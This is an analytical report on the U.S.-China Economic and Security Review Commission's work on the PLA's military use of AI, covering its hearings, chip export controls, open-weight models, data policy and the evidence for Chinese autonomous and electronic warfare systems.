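# The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on China's military use of AI

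## What is the commission, and what does it mean by intelligentized warfare?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body that the US Congress set up in October 2000 to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It also studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and since at least 2017 it has heard evidence on how the PLA plans to fight with artificial intelligence. The PLA calls this intelligentized warfare, meaning war in which AI and related technologies are used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. In 2024 the commission proposed a US programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, so the basis for its claims about the PLA matters.

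The commission's charter requires it to study China's military doctrine as well as trade. Congress listed eleven subjects that every annual report must discuss. One is China's "military plans, strategy and doctrine", together with the PLA's budget, organization and modernization goals. Others include Chinese cyber operations, American investment in China and the adequacy of US export controls. Whether American chips end up in Chinese weapons research falls under several of these subjects.

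The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of the twelve commissioners, according to USCC's *About Us* page. Each party's leaders therefore pick six, whichever party controls Congress. Commissioners serve two-year terms, which the leaders can renew, and a nonpartisan staff supports them.

### Hearings, reports and commissioned studies

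The commission gathers much of its evidence in public hearings, where outside experts submit written statements and answer questions. Witnesses give their own views. Jacob Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, began by telling the commissioners that the policy views were "solely mine". A witness's claim becomes a finding of the commission only if the commissioners adopt it in a text of their own. The commission also uses hearings to prepare later work. In a letter to Congress about its *Hearing on China's Military Reforms*, it promised to examine the same issues in greater depth in its 2018 annual report.

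The commission's annual report is normally due by 1 December, in both unclassified and classified form. For the *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the commission held six public hearings and took testimony from 50 expert witnesses, and all twelve members voted to approve the report. Commissioners also received classified briefings from the military and the intelligence agencies, and put some of what they learned into a classified annex. None of the six hearings had AI in its title. They covered manufacturing, space, energy, supply chains, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The unanimous vote shows that appointees of both parties accepted the wording, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

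Each annual report ends with recommendations to Congress, the President or both. The latest, released on 18 November 2026, makes 30 recommendations and marks ten as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The charter lets the commission hold hearings and request information from federal departments, including the Pentagon and the CIA, but does not let it compel Congress or the President to act on its advice.

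The commission also pays outside researchers for studies, and its staff write shorter papers. Recent examples in USCC's *Research* listing include a contracted study of threats to undersea cables and a staff glossary of AI technology, both from autumn 2026. A contracted study starts with a public request for proposals. One request, described in The National Interest's *Congressional Request For Proposal Solicits Expert Report on Chinese Weapons*, was for an assessment of several classes of advanced Chinese weapons, including "unmanned and artificial intelligence-equipped weapons". Bidders also had to assess what the weapons meant for the United States and which countermeasures it might take. A contracted study presents the contractor's conclusions, just as testimony presents the witness's.

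### Three stages of modernization

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages, which Stokes summarized for the commission. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, such as ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Informatization means linking that equipment through networks, for uses such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization, the last stage, means bringing AI, quantum computing, big data and other emerging technologies into the joint force, in which the army, navy, air force and other services fight together.

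Elsa Kania (2017), in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the Chinese term, 智能化, could also translate as "smart". She kept the coinage "intelligentization" because a Chinese military journal had used it and because it preserves the parallel with informatization. The parallel matters because the PLA presents AI as the next step after informatization in a long programme, and builds it on the networks from that earlier step.

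The term is also very broad. Pentagon analysts, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, define the change as the full integration of AI, big data, advanced computing "and other technologies". Under that definition, almost any purchase of modern computing equipment can pass as evidence that the PLA is intelligentizing, so readers of commission documents have to ask which technology the word refers to.

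In 2020, the Chinese Communist Party stopped treating the three stages as a sequence. Its Central Committee set a 2027 goal to "accelerate the integrated development" of all three, which Stokes takes to mean making progress on every stage at the same time. The PLA had some reason to think it could do this, because it also declared in 2020 that it had achieved full mechanization, though informatization was still under way. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has also set goals for the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and to become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The Pentagon's preface, as reproduced by Small Wars Journal, gives the latter date as 2049.

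These dates appear often in American writing about the PLA, and it is easy to read too much into them. The 2027 goal is to go faster, but there is no public number of systems fielded or units equipped that would let an outsider judge in 2027 whether the PLA had met it. The 2035 and mid-century goals concern the armed forces as a whole, and the PLA could reach either with a lot of AI or fairly little.

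### Why the PLA wants AI

Chinese military scholars describe modern war as a confrontation between systems, which one side wins by breaking the other's system. They call this "systems destruction warfare". The PLA has been turning the idea into an operational concept called multidomain precision warfare. Stokes told the commission that the reasoning starts from the US military's main strength, its networking. Forces that share information come to depend on each other, and an enemy can attack any point of dependence.

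Suppose an aircraft finds an enemy ship and sends its position by satellite to a distant destroyer, which then fires on the ship. If an attacker jams the satellite link, the destroyer can't take part in that engagement, even though it is undamaged. China can therefore target the internet, satellite and radio links and the supply systems that US forces depend on, which are weak points, without having to match those forces ship for ship or tank for tank.

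AI's role is to find those weak points during the fighting. Units move and operators switch to backup links, so a target list drawn up before the war becomes outdated. Keeping it current requires collecting, transmitting and sorting data from many sensors at what Stokes called "a speed only computers can match".

Communication links are a weakness for the PLA too. Kania pointed out in 2017 that an enemy can jam or hack a drone controlled by satellite, and that the PLA knew this well, having reportedly jammed American Global Hawk surveillance drones over the South China Sea. She thought the PLA might therefore rely less on satellite control than the United States does and move faster towards drones that can act by themselves. Such drones could also attack in swarms large enough to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. In October 2022, Xi publicly called on China to speed up work on "unmanned,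 intelligent combat capabilities".

But attacking an opponent's links does not always take AI. The USCC's 2025 report described anti-satellite weapons as part of a Chinese strategy to blind and disorient US forces at the start of a war. A missile doesn't need machine learning to find a satellite in a known orbit. AI should matter most where targets move and conditions change quickly, which is also where it is hardest to get right. So some of the danger that commissioners see in the doctrine would remain even if Chinese military AI turned out to be mediocre. Evidence for the doctrine as a whole is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

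### How the idea reached the commission

The idea of intelligentized warfare came before the commission at its *China's Advanced Weapons* hearing on 23 February 2017, more than two years before the 7 June 2019 hearing with which accounts of its work on the subject tend to start. Kania, then an analyst at a consultancy called the Long Term Strategy Group, testified in a panel on space, unmanned and AI weapons. Her written statement had "Intelligentized" in its title.

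Most of that statement is a list of Chinese drones by military service. The part on AI relies on PLA writings. A 2011 PLA dictionary defined an intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In 2013 the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, published a strategy textbook that forecast "unmanned, intangible, silent" warfare. In 2016, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. Kania concluded from material like this that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war. She was more guarded about civilian progress in AI, writing only that its eventual military use was "not unlikely".

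The commission published a contracted study, *China's Advanced Weapons Systems*, in 2018. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported the study's finding that Beijing was shifting its focus from "informatized" weapons to "intelligentized" ones. Another witness, Nurkin, wrote that the technologies behind intelligentization were still being developed and tested, and that advanced "cognitive" and autonomous capabilities would become dominant only over roughly two decades.

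At a 2017 hearing about hardware, AI shared a panel with anti-satellite weapons. USCC's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) put artificial intelligence in its subtitle, next to new materials and new energy, and tied it to military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology serve the military and military technology serve civilian uses. Kania testified again, on the first panel, and this time her whole statement, *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, was about AI. When Stokes testified in 2024, he referred the commissioners to it for a detailed account of the PLA's research, development and experiments. That makes it the main early statement on the subject in the commission's record, though not the first.

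The commission was ahead of the Pentagon's public reporting on intelligentized warfare. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military mentioned the concept only once in 2019 and did not discuss it substantively until September 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new intelligentized approach to warfare, says Pentagon* (2020). By November 2026, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) had a separate chapter on China's attempt to control AI, from chips to finished models.

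### Where the evidence comes from

PLA writings are the main source for the doctrine, but they differ in weight. An article by a single officer does not commit the leadership as a Central Committee communiqué does. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), from the research organization CNA, surveys 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020. Its authors include Kevin Pollpeter, a fellow witness of Kania's in 2017. A survey like this can establish what Chinese military writers expect of future war, but not whether any unit is able to fight that way.

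Open publications are also easy to misread. Kania noticed that fewer Chinese papers had appeared in recent years on using drones to guide long-range missiles, and suggested that this could mean the PLA had moved from theory to practice. She may have been right, but if analysts treat many papers as a sign of interest and few papers as a sign of progress, no pattern of publication could be evidence against the programme.

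Procurement records bring analysts closer to hardware, because a military that asks for bids has at least a budget and a requirement. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, reported on records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked bodies repeatedly sought high-end chips from the American firm Nvidia for uses including nuclear simulation and AI development. Such records show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it was delivered or used in the field. This difference is easy to miss. In 2017, for example, Kania cited a call for bids as the source for stating that a PLA electronic warfare department had acquired drones.

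Press reports vary more in reliability than any other source. The best include physical evidence, such as the satellite images behind a 2016 Fox News report of a Chinese reconnaissance drone on Woody Island in the South China Sea. The worst repeat claims from other unreliable reports. Kania flagged one claim, that a particular drone could guide China's anti-ship ballistic missile, as online rumour and Russian reporting that Chinese media had then repeated. Even good images of a drone don't show how much of the flying its software does, which matters for this subject.

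Official US reports draw on intelligence that outsiders never see, which gives them authority but also makes them hard to check. They have been fairly restrained about intelligentized warfare. According to California Insider, analysts judged in the Pentagon report covering 2024 that China was still developing both the concepts and the capabilities it would need. Other writers also cite these reports. Stokes cited the Pentagon's 2022 report for the PLA's concept of multidomain precision warfare, so a later author who cites both Stokes and the Pentagon on that point has only one source, though there appear to be two.

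## How does civilian AI reach the PLA?

Companies and universities do most of China's leading AI research, so the PLA has to get much of its AI from outside the defence industry. China's policy for this is called military-civil fusion. The commission examined the policy at length in 2019, but by 2026 it was also studying channels that hardly depend on it, such as free AI models, which a PLA unit can download as easily as anyone else.

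### Who runs military-civil fusion

Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017, the Communist Party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it, and ministries and provincial governments wrote their own plans under it. Much of the exchange happens below the government level, where state-backed funds invest in companies whose products have military uses, and the PLA and state-owned defence groups issue contracts. Some universities that teach civilian students, including Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, also do a great deal of defence research.

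The commission addressed this in its 2019 annual report, in a section on emerging technologies and military-civil fusion that followed a hearing that June. It said Beijing wanted the fusion policy to strengthen the defence sector with civilian innovation and to speed up economic growth, and used government-supported venture capital funds to pursue both aims. The commissioners worried most about the policy's breadth and opacity, because an American university or company could work with a Chinese partner on something harmless and unknowingly help the PLA.

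If a Chinese company writes software that recognizes vehicles in street-camera footage, the PLA could buy it through a tender and have the company retrain it on drone images. That purchase would probably leave a public record. A defence institute could also hire the engineers who wrote the software, or start a joint project with their old professor, and outsiders might never find out. Analysts therefore know more about purchases than about the movement of people and ideas, though that movement may matter more.

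It is unclear how far the policy works in practice. Kania, who testified at the 2017 and 2019 hearings, and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that Americans often describe fusion as more complete than it is, and that much of it was still an aspiration. Chinese law requires companies to help with national security work, but that does not show how often the PLA uses this power or how useful the help is. Private firms also have a reason to avoid military ties, which can put them on a US trade blacklist.

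The commission has had little chance to question people with direct knowledge of how civilian AI reaches the PLA. In late July 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, led its first delegation to China in seven years, and he complained that it did not get many of the meetings it had sought, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, said Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. Executives at leading technology firms take risks and gain little by speaking frankly with commissioners. Their reluctance is understandable given what the commission recommends, but it leaves the commission relying heavily on documents and on outside experts who read them.

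### Chips

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to the commission on 13 April 2023 about how China builds AI into its armed forces and what chip export controls could do about it. Until October 2022, the United States had mostly tried to block particular military buyers and military uses. But under military-civil fusion, a civilian company can buy a chip and let a military laboratory use it, so that month the US government restricted the most powerful AI chips for every buyer in China. Officials no longer had to prove where each chip would end up, but the rule also applied to Chinese hospitals and online shops.

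In its 2026 annual report, the commission called the gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to the controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). China still trails in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software many AI developers rely on. The commission also found that Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan series, lag behind the best from Nvidia and AMD (AsiaOne, 2026, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, relaying Reuters).

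PLA-linked buyers have kept trying to get the American chips. The procurement records 吳 described list four Nvidia models, the A100, H100, H800 and H200, with stated uses that include cybersecurity. One purchase seems to have gone through. According to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a university with deep PLA ties bought H200 chips in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. 吳 identified the buyer as Northwestern Polytechnical and said it had also rented computing power.

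Renting chips abroad is harder to police than smuggling them, because the chips never enter China. A Chinese firm can use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the commission found that Chinese companies were renting chips this way. The US Commerce Department issued rules against the practice in the same week as the commission's annual report.

Washington had also begun allowing some legal chip sales to China again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026, though Stan reported that the company had stopped shipping them by November. Licensing some buyers while blacklisting others works only if officials can tell them apart and stop the licensed buyers from passing chips to the blacklisted ones. The 2022 rule was meant to avoid this problem.

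Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but running one takes far fewer. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fills about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and eight H200s together hold slightly more than that. A small order of chips is therefore poor evidence that the PLA is training its own large models, but it might be enough to run a model that someone else trained.

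### The argument of "Two Loops"

Most leading Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download for free and run. Luong (2026) argued in *Two Loops*, a working paper for the commission, that this weakens the case for relying on chip controls.

Luong's argument starts with computing power, which the United States has far more of. By her figures, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. These were the largest training runs in their respective countries in 2025. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The main Chinese cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion. Chinese labs' models still came close to the leading American ones.

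Many Chinese models use an architecture called mixture of experts, in which only the most relevant part of the model processes each piece of text, so each answer takes much less calculation. One large Qwen model has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion at a time, or about 9 per cent. Labs can learn from one another's published models and build on them. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025, drew on both Qwen and Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta.

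Luong's digital loop begins when outsiders adopt these models. By the time she wrote, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Their work helps improve the models, and better models attract more users.

In the physical loop, cheap models make it affordable to put AI into production lines, warehouses and robots. Those machines generate data about the physical world that can't be collected from the internet, and Chinese firms use it to improve their next models. China has more manufacturing than any other country, so it can collect more of this data than its rivals.

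Export controls mainly affect the digital loop by limiting access to the chips used to train the most advanced models. They do little to stop a factory from running a small model and recording what its robots do. Luong concluded that even successful controls on training might not prevent China from building an advantage in industrial AI.

Price is weak evidence of how much computing a model needs. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, cost a quarter as much per unit of text as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. However, three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the state also subsidizes the users. The figures on active parameters are better evidence, but they don't show how much memory a model needs. A mixture-of-experts model reduces calculation but not memory use, because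 the whole model usually has to stay loaded. Memory is one of the areas in which the commission found China behind.

The annual report's finding about a large computing gap is consistent with *Two Loops*, since Luong accepted that the controls constrain training. The PLA's orders are harder to reconcile with her argument. If open models had made advanced chips much less important, military laboratories would have little reason to keep seeking Nvidia's best chips. Perhaps they want them for jobs that open models don't do, such as nuclear simulation. It seems more likely that computing power still matters to them, and that cheaper models let them do more with whatever chips they can get.

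### PLA orders for DeepSeek and Qwen

*Two Loops* is about industrial strength, so evidence linking open models to the PLA has to come from other sources. Some of it appeared two days after the commission's annual report, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation. The committees, both chaired by Republicans, were mainly concerned that American companies had come to depend on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China called this an attempt to get the companies "addicted" in the headline of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

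The investigators also cited PLA procurement records that name specific AI models. In one case, the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. Other records concerned cyber ranges (closed networks for practising attack and defence) with functions labelled "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". PLA bodies had also looked at Chinese models for writing software and generating medical records. These details come from ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a reworked agency story. Its headline presents the military as already using the models, which procurement records alone can't show.

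Open-weight models suit the PLA partly because some of the planned work was for internal networks with no connection to the internet. They can run there, on whatever machine holds the file. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, would be useless on such a network because users normally reach it through the developer's servers. The PLA can also retrain an open-weight model on secret documents without showing them to the developer.

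For the same reason, an order that names DeepSeek is weak evidence about the company itself. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company may not have known about their use or agreed to it. The PLA could have chosen Llama instead. Military-civil fusion as the term was used in 2019, with its funds and partnerships, may have played no part.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing lab that grew out of Tsinghua University. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The House investigators found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. Unlike a download, these visits point to a relationship. The investigators did not disclose what the visitors discussed, and an officer can visit an AI company to buy something, to recruit, or just to see a demonstration. Their published report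 has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and there is also a classified annex.

The House committees and *Two Loops* explain the progress of Chinese models differently, and their explanations lead to different policies. Luong gave Chinese engineers much of the credit. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that much of the apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, which a lab can do by putting huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and training its own on the answers. Both accounts can be partly right. But the more Chinese labs have relied on extraction, the more they have saved on computing by drawing on American spending, and the more the United States could slow them by guarding access to its models as well as its chips. That would also leave the PLA with weaker models to download.

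### Data

The commission held a hearing devoted to data, USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), on 30 April 2026. In written testimony that month, Joseph Lin (2026) wrote that China uses data for AI development and military capabilities as well as for spying. Lin treated stealing data, keeping access to a network and disrupting that network in a crisis as parts of one continuous operation. To support this, he cited a 2025 US intelligence assessment that Beijing could consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it thought a major conflict was imminent. That assessment is relevant to sabotage but is not evidence that the PLA trains military AI on stolen data.

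In August the commission's staff examined data that China collects at home. USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) begins with Beijing's 2020 decision to class data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital. Chinese companies may now count data as an asset on their balance sheets, and some have listed data sets for sale on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The staff concluded that Beijing wanted to use data to raise productivity, advance its AI, and improve intelligence collection and military capabilities.

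The clearest military example in the brief, as Guancha relayed it from Reuters, is robots. China's factories produce large amounts of high-quality data for training machines that act in the physical world, and the staff thought this might give China an advantage in robot software for both commercial and military use. The commercial advantage is easy to believe. The military one needs more support, because a robot arm in a car plant works under steady light on parts it has handled thousands of times, while a battlefield robot has to cope with smoke, mud and people trying to destroy it. Balance and grip should carry over fairly well from the factory, but judgement about what to do next probably won't.

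By November the commission was using stronger language. The August brief was about turning data into "capital". The data chapter of the 2026 annual report is titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", and its subtitle is about turning data into "assets and ammunition", according to USCC's contents list. The word "fuse" also recalls the language of 2019. The August brief supports "assets" well, citing a government decision, accounting rules and working exchanges. Its evidence for "ammunition" is weaker, consisting of a stated ambition and a possible advantage in robotics.

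Some outside researchers make claims about as broad as the commission's. In *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (2026), Maud Descamps of the Institute for Security and Development Policy, a Swedish research organization, argued that collecting civilian data in peacetime takes on a military character once the quality of data decides how well AI works. She cited the PLA's creation of an Information Support Force as evidence that China increasingly treats data as a military resource. A new force does suggest that the PLA takes its networks and data seriously. But her argument could make nearly any data set look military, and some are far more useful in war than others. To find an American submarine or tell a warship from a decoy, an AI system needs sonar recordings and radar returns from real submarines and warships. Chinese factories and shopping apps produce almost none of that data, so the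 PLA has to collect most of it with its own ships, aircraft and satellites, or steal it.

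## What has the PLA fielded, and how much does it let machines decide?

The commission's most detailed public evidence on this question came from Stokes, at a hearing on 1 February 2024. He described extensive Chinese research and experiments with military AI, but said open sources had little information about the PLA fielding particular systems. He judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI".

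### What the PLA was buying

Stokes took his overview of PLA purchases from a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Its researchers reviewed 343 PLA equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment: intelligent and autonomous vehicles; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; predictive maintenance and logistics; information and electronic warfare; simulation and training; command and control; and automated target recognition, in which software picks out objects such as ships in sensor data.

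Much of this is office and workshop software. Predictive maintenance software, for example, uses sensor readings to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it in time. Stokes expected the PLA to adopt such tools early because companies already use similar ones. He thought it probably also used basic AI to sort surveillance data, helped by the image recognition that China had developed for policing its own population. He thought even mundane improvements like these could shift the military balance, because they give the PLA more capability for the same money.

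The contracts are better evidence than the Nvidia chip tenders, because a contract means the PLA found a seller, but they don't show whether the products worked. They also predate the PLA's orders for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen, so the seven areas reflect military AI before large language models became widely useful.

Software is also harder to observe from outside than ships or missiles, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to conclude that the PLA doesn't have it. In the hearing transcribed in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Commissioner Jacob Helberg asked whether the PLA was training AI models to aim propaganda at Americans. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, who testified beside Stokes, couldn't point to any public PLA research on training such models, though he would not have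 been surprised by it. Stokes thought it "prudent to assume" that the PLA was doing so, while admitting that good open information was lacking. Commissioner Michael Wessel had already gone further in a remark about Chinese data collection, saying that "if we can think of it, they have thought of it" and that they were probably putting it into practice.

Wessel's rule is useless for finding out what the PLA has, because it leads to the same conclusion whatever the evidence. It may still be sensible for a military planner, who has to prepare for bad surprises. US intelligence agencies were more careful a year later, when they judged that the PLA "likely planned" to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*.

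### Uncrewed and autonomous

A drone has no crew on board, but a person on the ground may be steering it the whole time. A fully autonomous aircraft would navigate, choose a target and fire without human control. Most systems fall between these extremes, and Stokes noted that no universal scale exists for measuring where. China exports more military drones than any other country, which shows that its factories are good at making them but is very little evidence of how well the drones can act alone.

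By 2025, all the PLA's services and regional commands were flying drones, for missions from surveillance to air-to-air attack, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025), a chapter of that year's annual report. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes one of the best-documented cases, citing a Reuters investigation. A Wing Loong 2 military drone had made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea since August 2025 while broadcasting false identities, including that of a British Typhoon fighter. The flights are good evidence that China uses the drone for deception, but they don't show that it makes decisions itself. An operator could have entered the false identities and flown the whole route by remote control.

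Swarms need more automation because one person can't steer dozens of aircraft at once. Stokes rated the swarming ability of China's commercial drone companies as world-class and thought the PLA could adopt it quickly. But software can keep a swarm in formation, avoid collisions and divide up a search area without judging whether a vehicle below is hostile, so a human could still approve every attack. This distinction between automated flight and automated attack decisions also applies to the Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to launch and control swarms. In 2025, the commission listed it among the aircraft that China's air force planned to deploy.

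The FH-97A, which China was still developing when Stokes testified, is closer to real autonomy. It resembles the American "loyal wingman" concept, in which an uncrewed aircraft flies in a team with a crewed fighter. It has to react to the fighter's movements by itself because a pilot in combat has no time to fly two aircraft, but the pilot could still decide whether to fire. Stokes expected such teams to do better than pilots alone, but thought that completely changing air combat would probably require fully autonomous aircraft, which are free of the physical limits of a human body.

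His judgment about lethal weapons is therefore narrower than it may sound. In his spoken statement he said Chinese drones were partly autonomous but still relied heavily on human operators. Some missiles can home in on a ship with nobody guiding them, but that automation is decades old and doesn't need AI. People can also disagree about what counts as "meaningful," and "appears" is an important qualifier because most of the evidence in this field is secret. Beijing's official position on lethal autonomous weapons was ambiguous enough to let it build them later.

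The commission had already sponsored studies of Chinese robotics in 2016 and of advanced weapons in 2018. Nurkin's forecast that autonomous capabilities would take about two decades to become dominant still looked reasonable in 2024.

### Three levels of AI in command

Stokes expected the PLA to bring AI into command and control in three steps, each harder than the last. The PLA would first disrupt the enemy's command, mainly through cyberattacks, where AI was already fairly mature. Such disruption includes attacks on the enemy's AI, for instance by feeding it misleading data. The commission reported in 2025 that the PLA was developing tactics against rivals' algorithms, data and computing capacity.

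At the second level, AI would help direct the PLA's own forces in a battle or campaign. It might coordinate a swarm, decide which guns should get scarce ammunition, or draft plans for a commander. Chinese military experts call the more ambitious version a "command brain". Stokes cited one concrete example, an April 2023 news report that the PLA had tested an AI system for aiming artillery.

More examples have appeared since, though they are less dramatic than their descriptions suggest. In its 2025 report the commission said a simulated drill that May marked the Chinese navy's first operational deployment of an AI system for assisting decisions. The system helped make a guided-missile frigate stealthier. The newspaper article that the commission cited was about trimming the ship's magnetic field, which mines can detect. This is useful and may well have been a first for the navy, but it is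 a narrow technical adjustment, very different from choosing what the frigate should attack.

A year later, Chinese researchers presented a system that uses AI agents to find and identify targets in satellite images. In one port-monitoring experiment, the recognition model failed because other work was occupying the processors. The system diagnosed the fault and switched to another model without human help, according to South China Morning Post's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). The decision it made by itself was about which program to run. The researchers left deployment in larger, real applications for future work.

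The third level is advice on strategic or political decisions, such as whether to go to war. Stokes expected Beijing to hesitate to use AI this way in the near and medium term because the technology would still be immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, above all over nuclear weapons. His reasoning is persuasive for any formal role, but AI could influence such a decision informally if staff officers used it to select and summarize the intelligence that reached Xi. This makes the second and third levels harder to separate in practice than in theory.

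### The electronic warfare claim

In electronic warfare, each side tries to detect, jam or deceive the other's radars and radio links. The commission's 2025 report cited two recent Chinese systems as evidence of a push towards intelligentized warfare. One was a "6G-based" platform from June 2025. The other, which reportedly appeared that July, was an AI-powered system "capable of detecting and suppressing U.S. radar signals" as far away as Guam, the Marshall Islands and Alaska.

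The footnote to that sentence lists three news stories, none of them from July 2025. One is about the 6G system and another is about a very small drone. The only one that fits the second claim is Chen's *China's military AI detects secret radar links*, published in the South China Morning Post on 16 August 2024, almost a year before the supposed unveiling. It reported that Chinese AI had detected recurring signals around Guam, the Marshall Islands, Alaska's Aleutian Islands and in the South China Sea. The scientists thought the signals showed American military radars working together.

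EurAsian Times' *As Deep As Alaska*, a second-hand account of the same story, gives more detail. A team led by Zhou Changlin at a PLA university had published the findings in a Chinese journal in May 2024. Radars produce more signal data than older methods of analysis can handle, so the researchers used AI to search it for patterns. They said they had worked from "actual reconnaissance data", which makes the result more than a simulation and means that some PLA sensor must have collected the signals.

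But finding a pattern in intercepted signals does not interfere with a radar. Suppressing a radar requires a powerful enough transmitter in the right place at the right moment. The EurAsian Times uses the word "suppress" about different research, a paper on spectrum-monitoring equipment by Yang Kai of the Beijing Institute of Technology and his colleagues, who said the technology would let the Chinese military detect, decode and suppress enemy signals. The commission may have conflated the two projects. It also seems to have presented the places where the signals occurred as the range of a weapon.

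The cited source supports a published research result obtained with real intercepts. It is not evidence of a public display of a new system in July 2025, much less of a fielded jammer that can reach Alaska. USCC's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) corrects a different passage of the chapter, about a disinformation campaign. The online chapter has a note about that correction but none about the electronic warfare sentence.

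The 6G example also depends on its developers' claims. They said their device could jam and communicate on the same frequencies at once and create more than 3,600 false radar targets, according to Army Recognition's *China develops first 6G electronic warfare system*. These claims are not evidence that a PLA unit has the device.

Chinese electronic warfare can still do harm. J. Michael Dahm, who testified to the commission in 2024 about the PLA's battlefield networks, has described mobile jammers, direction-finding arrays and satellite interception sites on three reefs in the South China Sea. Asia Times reported that together they can locate foreign forces and overwhelm their sensors. This equipment is already in place, and most of what it does was possible long before modern AI. For American ships in those waters, it is a greater concern than the radar study.

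The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), published a month later, was more cautious about AI. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, it said that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems", which falls well short of saying that the PLA has deployed them. The Commission and the Pentagon agree about the direction in which the PLA is moving, but the Pentagon's wording is closer to what public evidence can support.

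In 2026 the commission paid more attention to what goes into AI than to what the PLA does with it. The ten chapters it lists for that year's annual report include one on data and one on the AI supply chain, but none has autonomous weapons or military command in its title. The finding on PLA demand for Nvidia chips concerns what the military wants to buy, and the commission has published no equally detailed update to Stokes's 2024 judgment on autonomy.

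### What could hold the PLA back

Stokes warned that money and grand plans would not be enough. China had modernized its forces partly by copying or stealing foreign technology, but intelligentization requires new technologies and new ways of fighting with them, and there may be no finished example to copy. American export controls could make this harder. The technical obstacle looks smaller now than it did in February 2024, because Chinese open-weight models have come close to the best American ones. Even with good language models, the PLA still has to learn how to fight with them.

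The PLA also lacked skilled people, and its branches did not cooperate easily. In 2024 most of its AI resources appeared to belong to the Strategic Support Force, a service created in 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Stokes thought this force might be unwilling to share its systems, and that other services might not want to depend on it. The PLA broke up the force that April and divided its work among several new ones. This removed one powerful service, but data may now have to pass between more organizations.

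Corruption is a particular danger for AI because a buyer can't judge software by looking at it, and a supplier can rehearse a demonstration. Between July and December 2023, corruption investigations removed at least 15 senior officers and executives from the PLA and China's defence industry. The commission noted that many had ties to the missile force or to the department that develops equipment. Experts it cited expected the purges to slow weapons modernization and weaken command in the short term. Stokes added that the PLA's many new ships and aircraft will age together, and the cost of maintaining them could leave less money for AI.

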